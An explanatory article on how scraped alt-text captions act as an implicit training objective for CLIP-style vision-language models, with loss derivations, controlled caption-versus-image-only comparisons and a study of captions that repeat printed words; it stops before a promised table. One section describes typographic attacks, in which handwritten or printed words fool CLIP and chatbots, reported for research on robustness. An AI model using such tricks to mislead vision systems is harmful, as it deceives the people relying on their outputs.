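# How Web Image Captions Determine What Vision-Language Models Learn to See

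## How scraped captions become a training objective

A contrastive vision-language model is a neural network that learns to match images with text. Its vision encoder turns an image into an embedding (a list of several hundred numbers), and its text encoder does the same for text. Training adjusts both encoders so that an image's embedding is similar to the embedding of its own text and dissimilar to those of other images' text. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, made the method famous. Developers have since reused its encoders in image generators, search tools and chatbots that accept images.

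The text for this training comes from the web, and in the big public datasets it is alt text, the short description that a web page can attach to an image for readers who cannot see it. People write alt text for blind visitors, search rankings or product catalogues, and quite often software just fills in a file name. Once a developer pairs the text with its image and treats the pair as a correct match, the text serves as the correct answer in training, even though nobody wrote it for that purpose. Learning a visual property then lowers the model's training error only if the property helps to predict the text.

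### What alt text is for

An HTML image tag points to a picture file and can carry text in an `alt` attribute. Google gives site owners `<img src="puppy.jpg" alt="Dalmatian puppy playing fetch"/>` as an example of good alt text. A screen reader reads this text aloud in place of the picture, and a search engine can use it to index the page without analysing the picture.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, publishes guidance that ties alt text to the purpose of the image. Its *Images Tutorial* recommends a short statement of the essential information for an informative picture and an empty attribute for a decorative one. For an icon that works as a button, W3C's draft page *Image concepts* tells web authors to describe the function rather than the image, so a drawing of a printer gets the text "print". For a picture of lettering, authors should repeat the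 words shown. Another W3C draft, *informative images*, adds that alt text can usually do its job "without describing exactly what the image looks like". This is good advice for helping people who use screen readers, but it means that a model learning to see is trained on captions in which even conscientious authors leave out most of what is visible.

Search ranking encourages a different kind of alt text. Google calls alt text the most important attribute for providing metadata about an image and recommends using keywords in it appropriately. It warns against keyword stuffing, and its example of the bad practice includes "pups", "labrador", "wolfhound", "pointer" and "cheap dogfood" for a photo of a puppy. Most of those words are false of the picture or at least irrelevant to it. Shops' alt text tends to be a product name with tags attached.

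Some alt text was not written by a person. HTTP Archive's *Accessibility* (2025), a chapter of a yearly survey that crawls about 17 million sites a month, found that roughly 8.5 percent of alt texts end in a file extension such as .jpg, typically because an authoring tool inserted the file name. Around 13 to 14 percent of images had no alt attribute, another 30 percent had an empty one, and very few alt texts reached 100 characters.

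WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, scans the home pages of the million most popular sites every year. In the February 2026 scan, the average page had 66.6 images, and more than one image in four had missing, repetitive or questionable alt text (Lancaster and Cutmore, 2026, *The WebAIM Million Report 2026*). On 53.1 percent of the pages, at least one image had no alt attribute. Of the alt text that did exist, 10.8 percent was a file name, a placeholder such as "image" or "blank", or a duplicate of adjacent text (Wissiak, *Unpacking the WebAIM Million report*). Earlier scans found that 18.5 percent of images had no alt text in 2025 (WebAIM, 2025) and 26 percent had none in 2021 (WebAIM, 2021), the figure closest in time to the first public training sets. Popular home pages are not a fair sample of everything a crawler visits, so these numbers are only a rough guide to the raw material.

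An image without accompanying text cannot form a pair, so it never reaches the model. By HTTP Archive's count, this excludes more than two in five images before anyone applies a filter.

### Why train on this text at all

The standard way to build a vision system used to be to choose a list of categories, pay people to sort images into them, and train a network to predict the category. ImageNet, the best-known benchmark of this kind, has 1,000 categories in its usual form. In the paper that introduced CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) objected that a network trained this way can only be as general as its list, because adding a concept requires more labelled data. Even the largest efforts of the time, which used hashtags and noisy automatic labels, were limited to 1,000 and 18,291 classes respectively.

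"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision", the paper that introduced CLIP, gives three reasons for training on natural language. Words can express a far wider range of visual concepts than any list of categories. Training can scale because the text already exists and annotators don't have to put it into a fixed format. Training on text also links the network's image representations to language, which makes zero-shot classification possible. To sort photos of dogs by breed, for example, a user embeds the breed names and assigns each photo to the name with the closest embedding, with no further training. On ImageNet, CLIP matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard supervised network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 was trained on. The best earlier zero-shot result the paper cites was 11.5 percent.

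The argument worked, but it relies on the somewhat doubtful assumption that if language can express a visual property, people will have written about that property next to images. English has words for "the cup is to the left of the plate", but a shop selling the cup has no reason to use them.

### From web pages to training pairs

For CLIP, OpenAI collected 400 million image-text pairs from what Radford and colleagues call "a variety of publicly available sources on the Internet". The text may well include titles and descriptions as well as alt text. To select the pairs, they compiled 500,000 queries, starting with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia and adding common two-word phrases, titles of frequently searched articles and entries from WordNet, a dictionary database. A pair was eligible if its text contained one of the queries, regardless of what the image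 showed. They included at most 20,000 pairs per query so that common words would not dominate the dataset.

To train Google's ALIGN model, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, gathered 1.8 billion images with raw English alt text and skipped most of the cleaning used for earlier alt-text datasets. They dropped texts shorter than three words or longer than twenty, texts with very rare tokens, and any text shared by more than ten images, such as "1920x1080" or "alt_img". Many poor captions remained. A random sample from the training set includes a decent caption, "motorcycle front wheel", but also "file frankfurt airport skyline 2017 05 jpg" and "thumbnail for version as of 21". They bet that scale would make up for the noise, and on the usual benchmarks it did. ALIGN reached 76.4 percent zero-shot accuracy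 on ImageNet, about the same as CLIP.

Neither company released its data. LAION, a community research organisation, set out to fill the gap, first with *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) and then with the much larger *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022). To build LAION-5B, the team started from Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of some three billion web pages about once a month. Their software went through the image tags in the archive's metadata, kept the ones with alt text, guessed the language, and downloaded the pictures. It threw out pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than five kilobytes of image, and then used OpenAI's CLIP to discard pairs whose text and image matched poorly, which cut about 50 billion candidates to just under 6 billion. Of these, 2.32 billion have English text and 2.26 billion have text in other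 languages. The remaining 1.27 billion have text too short or odd for the software to identify the language, much of it names of products and places, sometimes with search keywords mixed in. As an example of the English captions, the paper shows that a search for "A dog rolling in the snow at sunset" first returns a picture captioned "sun snow dog".

Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues introduced DataComp, which is both a dataset and a contest, in *DATACOMP* (2023). They extracted every image address with non-empty alt text from the Common Crawl snapshots of 2014 to 2022, about 88 billion after removing duplicates. They tried to download 40 billion of these and got 16.8 billion. After removing explicit or unsafe material and near-copies of test images, they had about 13.1 billion, from which they drew a random pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. Entrants choose which pairs to keep (or bring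 their own), while the organisers hold the training code and computing budget fixed. LAION's and DataComp's experiments both use OpenCLIP, the open software for training CLIP-like models.

### The contrastive loss

Training proceeds in batches. The software takes $N$ pairs at random, embeds all $N$ images and all $N$ texts, and scores every image against every text. The loss is the number that training tries to make small. Write $s_{ij}$ for the score of image $i$ against text $j$. With its two halves averaged, as CLIP does, the loss is

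$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii})}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij})}+\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii})}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ji})}\right],\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{x_i^{\top}y_j}{\sigma}$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of the image in pair $i$ and $y_i$ is the embedding of its text, both scaled to length 1. The index $j$ runs over all pairs in the batch, including $i$. The product $x_i^{\top}y_j$ is the cosine similarity of image $i$ and text $j$, which is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The temperature $\sigma$ is a positive number, learned along with the model's other parameters, that sets how strongly a difference in similarity counts. Logarithms are natural.

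The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right text, given an image and the $N$ texts to choose from. The second is the probability that it assigns to the right image, given a text and the $N$ images. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) calls the whole expression the symmetric InfoNCE loss. ALIGN adds the two halves and CLIP averages them, which only changes the scale. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each training step compared 32,768 correct pairings with more than a billion wrong ones.

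Jia and colleagues compare the first half of the training objective to ordinary image classification. The captions in each batch serve as the classes, and the text encoder computes the class labels from those captions.

### What the ideal score measures

What would a perfect model do here? Take an image $v$ and $N$ texts. One text came with $v$. The others came with unrelated images, so from the point of view of $v$ they are random draws from the general run of captions, $p(t)$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that text $i$ is the true partner is

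$$P(i\mid v,t_1,\dots,t_N)=\frac{p(t_i\mid v)\prod_{k\neq i}p(t_k)}{\sum_{j}p(t_j\mid v)\prod_{k\neq j}p(t_k)}=\frac{p(t_i\mid v)/p(t_i)}{\sum_{j}p(t_j\mid v)/p(t_j)}$$

where the second step divides top and bottom by the product of all the $p(t_k)$. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal these true ones. Now write $s(v,t)$ for the model's score, the cosine similarity divided by $\sigma$. The model's probabilities have the form $\exp(s)$ over a sum of $\exp(s)$, so the two expressions agree when $\exp(s)$ is proportional to the ratio $p(t\mid v)/p(t)$. Taking logarithms,

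$$s^{*}(v,t)=\log\frac{p(t\mid v)}{p(t)}+c$$

The first half of the loss alone would allow $c$ to vary from image to image, since adding the same amount to all of an image's scores cancels out, and the second half alone would allow it to vary from text to text. To satisfy both halves, $c$ must be the same for every image and text. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) writes the same quantity as $\log p(x\mid y)/p(x)$ for image $x$ and text $y$, which is equal by Bayes' rule. *A Mathematical Perspective On Contrastive Learning* (2025) expresses the same idea by writing the loss as a fit of two conditional distributions, text given image and image given text.

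A real model only approximates this, because it has to compute every score as an inner product of two short lists of numbers, and OpenAI capped the scaling so that no score could exceed 100. But the formula still shows what training pushes the model toward.

If changing a visual property while holding the rest of the image fixed leaves every text exactly as likely as before, then $p(t\mid v)$ does not change and neither does the ideal score. Detecting that property does not help the encoder meet the objective, however obvious the property is to a human. If every caption in the collection contained the words "stock photo", those words would be equally likely with every image, so the numerator and denominator would be equal and the logarithm of their ratio would be 0. Text contributes to training only where it distinguishes one image from others. ALIGN's rule against texts shared by more than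 ten images therefore removes captions that would have contributed little anyway.

The training loss rewards an encoder for detecting any property that correlates with the caption, even one the caption doesn't mention. If nearly all photographs captioned with the word "skiing" contain snow, then snow makes that word more likely, and an encoder that detects snow will score better on "skiing" whether or not anyone in the picture is wearing skis.

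### Two properties, one of them rarely mentioned

We can quantify this with a toy example in which images differ in just two properties, A and B. Each is present in half the images, independently of the other. Caption writers always mention A when it is present, but they mention B for only 1 percent of the images that have it. They never mention either property when it is absent.

How much does each property reveal about the caption? The measure is mutual information, which is what the ideal score (leaving out $c$) comes to on average over true pairs. In bits, using logarithms to base 2, the contributions are these:

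| Image | Caption | Contribution to the ideal score |
|---|---|---|
| has A | mentions A | +1 |
| lacks A | omits A | +1 |
| has A | omits A | −∞ (never happens) |
| lacks A | mentions A | −∞ (never happens) |
| has B | mentions B | +1 |
| has B | omits B | −0.0073 |
| lacks B | omits B | +0.0072 |
| lacks B | mentions B | −∞ (never happens) |

The value for the sixth row, for instance, comes from $0.99/0.995$, because captions omit B for 99 percent of the images that have B and for 99.5 percent of all images.

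For A, every true pair contributes 1 bit, so A carries 1 bit about the caption. For B, the caption mentions the property in 0.5 percent of true pairs, the image has it but the caption omits it in 49.5 percent, and the image lacks it in 50 percent. The average contribution is $0.005\times1-0.495\times0.0073+0.5\times0.0072$, or about 0.005 bits. The two properties are equally common and could be equally easy to see, but the captions make A about 200 times as informative as B.

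A batch of CLIP's size contains 32,768 (2^15) texts, so a model with no information about the image faces 15 bits of uncertainty about which text is right. Detecting A rules out half of the texts and reduces the uncertainty to 14 bits. Detecting B as well reduces it to about 13.995. Real captions differ in thousands of ways and a good encoder gets much further, but the loss stops falling once the right text stands out. If only one caption in a batch mentions a motorcycle, recognising the motorcycle is enough, and also recognising its colour and make doesn't lower the loss further.

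In a collection of 400 million pairs, a half-percent share is 2 million captions that mention B, so a large enough network trained for long enough may well still learn B. In the idealised mathematics it certainly would, because the ideal score for those captions depends entirely on B. But ignoring B raises the loss by only 0.005 bits, so a network with limited capacity or training time will use it first on properties like A. Only experiments can show how often real models fail to learn properties like B.

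### Captions as an implicit specification

CLIP's training captions can be called an *implicit specification* of what the model should detect. An implicit specification is the set of requirements that training data impose on a model though nobody stated them. In the toy example, "detect A" is a strong requirement and "detect B" is barely one.

The phrase claims too much if one leans on it, and there are a few places where it gives way.

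How quickly a model learns from captions depends on the training objective as well as the text. Radford and colleagues first tried training a network to predict the exact words of each caption. It learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times more slowly than a simpler version that predicted only which words occur, in no particular order. Replacing that prediction task with the contrastive one made learning another four times more efficient. With the same text, changing the objective thus made a roughly twelvefold difference in how fast the models learned these categories. Radford and colleagues attributed the difficulty of predicting exact words to the great variety of descriptions and comments that accompany images, most of which a contrastive model needs to get only roughly right.

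ALIGN's training loss compares images with texts but never images with images. On a benchmark of human similarity judgements, ALIGN beat the best earlier system at rating how well a picture and a caption go together (a correlation of 67.6 against 61.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), but it did worse than an earlier model at rating how alike two pictures are (77.2 against 81.3). Jia and colleagues suspect that the training objective is the cause, which seems likely, though they did not test it.

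Smaller engineering choices can also keep a model from learning what captions correctly describe. During training, ALIGN's software randomly flipped images left to right but left the text unchanged. A caption that correctly placed a cat on the left would then be paired about half the time with an image showing the cat on the right, which would teach the encoder to ignore the difference. CLIP's software cropped each image at random, with a similar effect on anything near the edges.

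Captions can also reward an encoder for representing a property of an image, but they can't forbid it from doing so, as a written specification could. If a property doesn't help match images to captions, the encoder may drop it or keep it, perhaps because it accompanies another property that does help. CLIP's vision encoder produces an internal representation, which a final layer converts into the embedding used in the loss. Information can remain in the representation but be missing from the embedding, and a system that reuses the encoder may read from either. A model may therefore be able to represent a property that is absent from the captions, even though this training didn't reward it for doing so. Leaving a property such as a person's apparent religion out of the captions does little to stop an encoder from registering it.

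The caption writers did not state these choices, but the people who assembled the data stated some of them. OpenAI chose which words count when it compiled its list of 500,000 queries, and ALIGN's ban on long texts removed the captions with room for several facts. Both were explicit decisions, even if no one made them with a particular visual property in mind.

Changing the training data changes the model even when the network, loss and amount of computation stay the same. Gadre and colleagues compare four versions of a network trained this way. Its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 72.8 percent with LAION-400M, 73.1 percent with LAION's two-billion-pair English set, 75.5 percent with OpenAI's private data, and 79.2 percent with their own selection from the DataComp pool. The choice of image-caption pairs made a difference of more than six points. But the pictures changed along with the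 captions in every comparison, so we can't tell from these results how much of the difference came from the text.

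## The same images trained with and without captions

In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested what captions contribute by training two vision encoders on the same 10 million images from DataComp. They trained one on the images and their captions, using CLIP's method, and the other on the images alone, using a method called DINO. Both encoders had the same architecture (ViT-B/16, a mid-sized vision transformer), started from scratch, and went through the data 20 times with the same optimiser and learning rate.

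DINO learns by comparing different views of the same image. It cuts several crops from a picture, alters their colours or blurs them, and trains a "student" network to give the same output for one crop as a "teacher" network gives for another. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's earlier weights, so training uses no labels or text.

### Similar on ImageNet, far apart on cars

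Liu and colleagues then froze each encoder and trained a simple linear classifier on its output, a standard test known as linear probing. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Test | With captions (CLIP) | Images only (DINO) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 broad categories) | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 74.7 | 54.1 |
| CUB (bird species) | 52.3 | 43.0 |
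| Flowers (flower species) | 78.7 | 80.7 |

Captions made almost no difference for broad categories, but they raised scores by more than 20 points for car models and about nine for birds. Liu and colleagues conclude that language helps an encoder distinguish things that look alike, but the flowers don't fit, since the image-only encoder did slightly better on them. Perhaps people who post cars on the web nearly always name the make and model, while people who post flowers often just write "flowers". Given how the contrastive loss works, that would explain the difference, but it's a guess, because the study didn't count the words in the captions. OpenAI's full-size CLIP does beat the original DINO on flowers (89.7 against 83.2), though those two models also learned from different images.

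Encoders with equal ImageNet scores can evidently be quite different. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) found something similar when comparing caption training with training on category labels. Methods that trace which parts of an image a network relies on showed differences that classification accuracy did not.

### The pairs on which the encoders disagree

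To see what had changed, Liu and colleagues searched the training images for pairs that one encoder placed close together (cosine similarity above 0.8) and the other placed far apart (below 0.5). In the examples they print, pairs close only for CLIP show the same kind of object or the same printed words, sometimes in very different styles, while pairs close only for DINO share colours and visual style.

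Because a few printed examples are weak evidence, the team added two small measurements. For images that each contained a different letter or digit, the average similarity was 0.877 in DINO's embeddings and 0.713 in CLIP's, so CLIP separates the characters better. For images of simple patterns such as grids and dots, DINO's average was lower, at 0.478 compared with CLIP's 0.497.

The second difference is tiny, and similarities from two separately trained networks aren't strictly on the same scale. But CLIP's embeddings are no more spread out than DINO's for patterns, so a general difference in spread is unlikely to explain the much larger gap for letters. The comparison is therefore decent evidence that captions make an encoder more sensitive to written characters, but thin evidence that image-only training makes it more sensitive to patterns. Captions probably increase sensitivity to writing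 because many web captions repeat words printed in the picture, as *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) argues.

### Inside a larger model

Chatbots that accept images usually connect a vision encoder to a language model. Liu and colleagues put each of their encoders into LLaVA-1.5, an open system of this kind, trained both versions the same way and tested them on 20 sets of multiple-choice questions. On the two sets that depend on reading words in pictures, the version with the caption-trained encoder scored 47.5 percent and the other scored 40.0 percent. Elsewhere the two scored about the same, with 46.2 percent each on general questions and 41.2 against 41.5 percent on reasoning.

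They also scored almost the same on documents and charts (33.2 against 33.1), which is odd because those are full of text. The images were only 224 pixels wide, so the print may have been too small for either encoder to read.

The gap also depends on the language model. When Qwen2-7B replaced Vicuna-7B, the lead on reading shrank to 3.8 points (51.4 against 47.6), and a new lead of 3.9 points appeared on general questions (57.9 against 54.0). The team chose each system's best checkpoint using the same questions they report results on, and they give no error bars. I therefore wouldn't make much of differences of a point or less, but the 7.5-point gap is harder to dismiss.

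Having captions seems to have mattered more than how the training used them. Using SigLIP's loss function, which scores each image-text pair separately, and using a ready-made language model as the text encoder both gave a slightly lower average than plain CLIP.

### How far ten million images can take the argument

Liu and colleagues trained on 10 million images, each seen 20 times, for a total of 200 million training examples. OpenAI's CLIP was trained on 12.8 billion, 64 times as many. Liu and colleagues name this difference in scale as the main limitation of their study. It matters because the benefit of captions changes with scale.

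In *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) had already compared CLIP with SimCLR, an image-only method, on matched images. SimCLR uses nearly the same contrastive loss as CLIP but matches an image with an altered copy of itself rather than with a caption. In that respect the comparison is cleaner than one between CLIP and DINO, which differ in their loss functions as well as in their use of text.

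Captions lowered average accuracy on new tasks when the image collection was small and raised it when the collection was larger. The change came at roughly 50,000 images with careful descriptions written by paid annotators, 200,000 with filtered alt text, and 500,000 with the titles that Flickr users give their photos. One carefully described image was worth about two with alt text or five with Flickr titles. When the team had a model write new captions for samples of the alt-text and Flickr images, their disadvantage against the carefully described set disappeared, which suggests that the text rather than the pictures had caused it.

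Santurkar and colleagues also found that SimCLR gained little from extra images beyond a certain point, and they suggested that a caption can be worth more than any number of images. Their largest training sets held 2 million images, however, and an experiment with 2 billion produced a different result.

### Choosing images instead of adding captions

In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of encoder on 2 billion images from MetaCLIP, an open dataset modelled on CLIP's. The image-only encoders were trained with DINOv2, the successor to DINO. Encoder sizes ranged from 1 to 7 billion parameters. The team connected each frozen encoder to the same language model, Llama-3 8B, and tested the combined model on 16 sets of questions about images.

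As the encoders grew from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, the average score of the caption-trained ones barely improved, from 52.3 to 53.0. The image-only ones rose from 49.0 to 53.9 and overtook them. On the four tests of reading and charts, the largest CLIP encoder still led, by about 35.3 to 31.4. But when Fan and colleagues extended the image-only training from 2 billion to 8 billion examples, the image-only score on those tests rose to 39.4 and the gap to CLIP closed.

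Fan and colleagues suspected that an encoder trained without captions could learn about writing from the text inside the images. To test this, they used SmolVLM2, a small model that answers questions about pictures, to filter the whole collection in two ways. A light filter used the prompt "Does this image contain any readable text? Answer only yes or no." and kept 50.3 percent of the images. A heavy filter selected charts, tables or documents with readable text and kept 1.3 percent. They then trained new image-only encoders on each filtered set for 2 billion examples, which meant repeating the heavily filtered set of some 26 million images about 77 times.

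The scores for the encoders with 2 billion parameters were:

| Training | Share of images | Reading and charts, average | ChartQA | DocVQA | TextVQA | OCRBench | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With captions (CLIP) | 100% | 36.1 | 32.8 | 26.0 | 52.6 | 32.9 | 72.2 |
| Images only | 100% | 26.8 | 23.3 | 19.0 | 49.2 | 15.6 | 72.8 |
| Images only, light filter | 50.3% | 33.2 | 31.4 | 23.0 | 51.3 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
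| Images only, heavy filter | 1.3% | 40.4 | 47.5 | 32.0 | 52.8 | 29.4 | 70.7 |

With the heavy filter, the image-only encoder outperformed CLIP without training on any captions. Its lead comes almost entirely from ChartQA and DocVQA, which test the kinds of images the filter selected, charts and documents. The two encoders are about equal on TextVQA, which asks about words in everyday photographs, and CLIP stays ahead on OCRBench, a broader reading test.

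The heavy filter also lowered scores on MMBench, one of the general tests, by about four points at both sizes for which the paper gives results. The light filter closed about two thirds of the gap with CLIP on reading, with almost no loss on other tests.

### What the two results allow

Adding captions to the same images changed what the encoder learned, and so did changing the images when there were no captions. Captions can therefore improve reading, but they aren't necessary for it. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, captions added 9.3 points on reading and charts, compared with 6.4 for the light filter and 13.6 for the heavy one. The fact that a CLIP model reads well doesn't by itself show that it learned to from captions.

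Fan and colleagues compare filtered images without captions to unfiltered images with captions, but they don't train a CLIP encoder on the filtered images with their captions. We therefore don't know whether the gains from filtering and captions would add together, or whether captions would contribute little once most images contain text.

Training sets chosen without any use of captions are also hard to find. MetaCLIP's builders chose its images by matching captions against a word list, as OpenAI did for CLIP. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) points out that this method balances the concepts in the text but overlooks their distribution in the images. DataComp's pool contains only images that had alt text, and other datasets go further and select by CLIP score. Even Fan and colleagues' filter relied on a model trained on images paired with text. In these studies, "without captions" means that no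 text entered the encoder's loss, though text still helped decide which images the encoder trained on.

The choice of images matters a great deal for image-only training. When Fan and colleagues used ImageNet, whose photographs mostly show single objects, encoders of up to 5 billion parameters never reached 5 on OCRBench. With the web images, the encoder with 5 billion parameters scored 22.1. (The web collection is also far larger, so the type of image can't take all the credit.)

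Image selection can't replace captions for everything. An image-only encoder has no matching text encoder, so it can't do zero-shot classification without further training on text. For the question-answering tests, the researchers added that training later, when they trained the language model on conversations about images.

### Follow-ups in 2026

Encoders trained with language still took the top ranks in the broadest recent comparison, *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which covered 210 systems built from 70 encoders and three small language models.

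Their results include Fan and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter image-only encoder, which scored about 12 on TextVQA. A large MetaCLIP encoder scored between 31 and 32 with the same two language models. The pair isn't matched, because the MetaCLIP encoder had trained on over six times as many examples. In Fan and colleagues' own tests, the image-only encoder had scored 47.4, only five points behind its CLIP counterpart. Those tests used a larger language model and roughly ten times as much instruction data, which may have made up for much of what the encoder lacked.

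Results for DINOv3, Meta's next image-only model, are also mixed. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that the model does far better than DINOv2 at classifying street signs, logos and products but remains well behind the best caption-trained model. The paper attributes this gap to the lack of image-text pairs but doesn't test that explanation.

*MonkeyOCRv2* (2026) compares frozen encoders of similar size attached to the same language model. DINOv3-B, which is trained without captions, scored 3.9 on OCRBench, against 10.6 for CLIP and 35.1 for SigLIP 2, a newer caption-trained model. Yet DINOv3-B beat CLIP on documents (26.5 to 20.1) and charts (28.9 to 22.2). Reading evidently involves several abilities, and captions don't help equally with all of them.

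Training the encoder on captions may make little difference for some kinds of knowledge. *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026) tested whether models trained to answer questions about pictures could apply general category names, such as "bird" for a robin, that had been withheld during that training. Replacing DINOv2, which is trained without captions, with a caption-trained encoder made no significant difference. This suggests that the language model supplied the link between robins and birds, although a null result from so few comparisons is weak evidence.

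In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) printed 1,481 words and names on photographs and measured how each changed an encoder's embedding, compared with a scrambled patch in the same place. In the two largest DINOv3 models, 60 percent of country names had their capital among the ten nearest words, compared with 55 percent in a CLIP model. CLIP was better at synonyms (20 percent against at most 10) and at matching a printed word to pictures of the thing it names.

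Almost none of this structure appeared in DINOv2 or in Fan and colleagues' encoder with 1 billion parameters, so neither size nor web images alone can be enough to produce it. Gjølbye and colleagues do not determine where it comes from. An encoder might link a word to the scenes in which it appears, or to other words printed in the same picture, as on a map or a poster that names both Germany and Berlin. DINOv3's images come mainly from public Instagram posts, where people often put text on the picture.

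## Text in images: captions that repeat printed words

An encoder that has learned to read can mistake a printed word for the thing it names. Two months after OpenAI announced CLIP, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* by putting wrong handwritten labels on everyday objects, which often changed CLIP's classification. In one example, which appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when it had a note reading "iPod" on it. OpenAI called this a typographic attack and pointed out in its summary, *Multimodal neurons*, that anyone with a pen can do it.

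To measure the effect, Goh and colleagues printed a word eight times over ImageNet photographs. Printing "pizza" over a chihuahua raised the probability of "pizza" to 83.7 percent and lowered that of "Chihuahua" from 17.5 to 1.5 percent. Printing "trash" on 1,000 photographs produced the answer "waste container" 95.4 percent of the time while changing less than 8 percent of the pixels. "Meow" produced "Siamese cat" 46.5 percent of the time. The team had searched for words that worked well, so a random word would presumably do worse.

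### Typographic attacks on newer models

Handwritten labels still mislead many models. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,162 photographs of objects next to a sticky note bearing an unrelated word, and asked models to choose between the object and the word. Nearly all models chose correctly when the writing was covered. When it was visible, the average accuracy of 99 CLIP-like models fell by 26 percentage points, and larger models were no less vulnerable than smaller ones. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 fell from 99.1 to 40.1 percent, which is worse than guessing.

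Among chatbots that accept images, size did help. GPT-4o, in its August 2024 version, lost only 2.7 points, and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, lost 8.2. The versions of LLaVA with 13 and 34 billion parameters both use an OpenAI encoder that scored 33.9 percent on its own, yet they scored 58.0 and 84.9 percent. The encoder's output must therefore still contain information about the object, which a stronger language model can use. (Swapping in a more robust encoder did not reliably help LLaVA in a preliminary test.)

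In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (July 2026) tested five open CLIP models trained on LAION's English data. They used an image editor to add realistic but misleading words to ImageNet photographs. The models named the right object 55 to 62 percent of the time and the printed word 31 to 37 percent. On a separate set of questions that require a chatbot to ignore text in the picture, Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 scored between 44 and 70 percent. We can't tell from those scores alone how many of the mistakes the text caused.

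### Counting repeated words in LAION

In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues argue that CLIP accidentally learned to read from web captions because so many of them repeat words printed in the image. They call these parrot captions, and they looked for them in 1.99 billion image-text pairs from LAION's English set.

The team ran DeepSolo, a program that finds and transcribes text in pictures, on every image. They then compared the words in the transcript with the words in the caption:

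$$\text{repeated share}=\frac{|C\cap T|}{|C|}$$

Here $C$ is the set of words in the caption and $T$ is the set of words in the transcript. One LAION caption reads "Be Mine Wall Clock", and the picture contains the words "Be Mine", so two of the caption's four words, or 50 percent, are repeated. Because the software misreads some words, the team also made a fuzzy count, which treats words as matching even if they differ by a few letters.

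They did the same for CC12M, a set of captioned web images whose makers selected pairs by fixed rules, without using CLIP:

| | LAION-2B | CC12M |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 1.99 billion | 9.2 million |
| Images that contain text | 54.6% | 37.1% |
| Caption words found in the image, exact match | 15.4% | 6.2% |
| Caption words found in the image, fuzzy match | 30.5% | 16.8% |
| Exact match, only images with text | 28.2% | 15.9% |
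| Fuzzy match, only images with text | 55.8% | 43.0% |

In a third of LAION pairs, at least one caption word appears as text in the image. The count of exact matches is probably too low, since a match is missed if even one letter is misread. The count of fuzzy matches may include some different words with similar spellings.

Pictures whose captions repeat printed words are often posters, book covers, advertisements, television screenshots or slides. Many show goods with a slogan, such as the one captioned "Flute is my super power Tote Bag". A shop that sells fifty tote bags puts the slogan in each caption to tell them apart. W3C's guidance also tells authors to repeat the words when a picture consists of lettering.

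Filtering probably made captions that repeat printed words more common. LAION kept only the pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored as a good match, and CLIP could already recognize printed words. CC12M, which was built without CLIP, has a much lower exact-match rate even among images that contain text. The two collections differ in other ways too, so the gap can't be attributed to the filter alone.

### Erasing the words

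If CLIP relies on printed words to match pictures with captions, erasing the words should lower the CLIP score, which measures the similarity between its embeddings of a picture and a caption. Lin and colleagues erased the text in LAION images, filled the gaps using the surrounding pixels, and scored the altered images against their original captions. Erasing any part of a picture might lower the score, so they also erased random areas, using the shapes of text areas from other images.

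| Image | Mean CLIP score |
|---|---|
| Contains text, unaltered | 0.336 |
| All text erased | 0.297 |
| Random areas erased instead | 0.326 |
| Only the words repeated in the caption erased | 0.299 |
| Random areas of that kind erased instead | 0.334 |
| Contained no text to begin with | 0.322 |

Erasing all the text lowered the score by about 0.038, while erasing random areas lowered it by about 0.010, so most of the drop came from losing the words themselves. Erasing only the repeated words had nearly the same effect as erasing all the text, although it did less damage to the picture. With the words gone, these images scored lower than images that never had text, because less in them matched their captions.

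Some pictures scored higher without their text, although the averages don't show this. In these pictures, the text had been a distraction, such as a watermark or the name "EMILY" printed on a bag.

For CC12M, the mean score fell only from 0.302 to 0.291, which the paper takes as a sign that CC12M's captions depend less on printed words. But that mean includes the nearly two thirds of images that contain no text to erase. If those images kept their scores, the mean for the rest fell by about 0.03, not very far from LAION's drop.

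### Training on parrot captions

The erasure test shows what a finished model uses, but it can't show where the habit came from. For that, Lin and colleagues trained new CLIP models on subsets of LAION with different amounts of repetition. Apart from the random samples, every image in these subsets contains text. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet for a ViT-B encoder, in percent:

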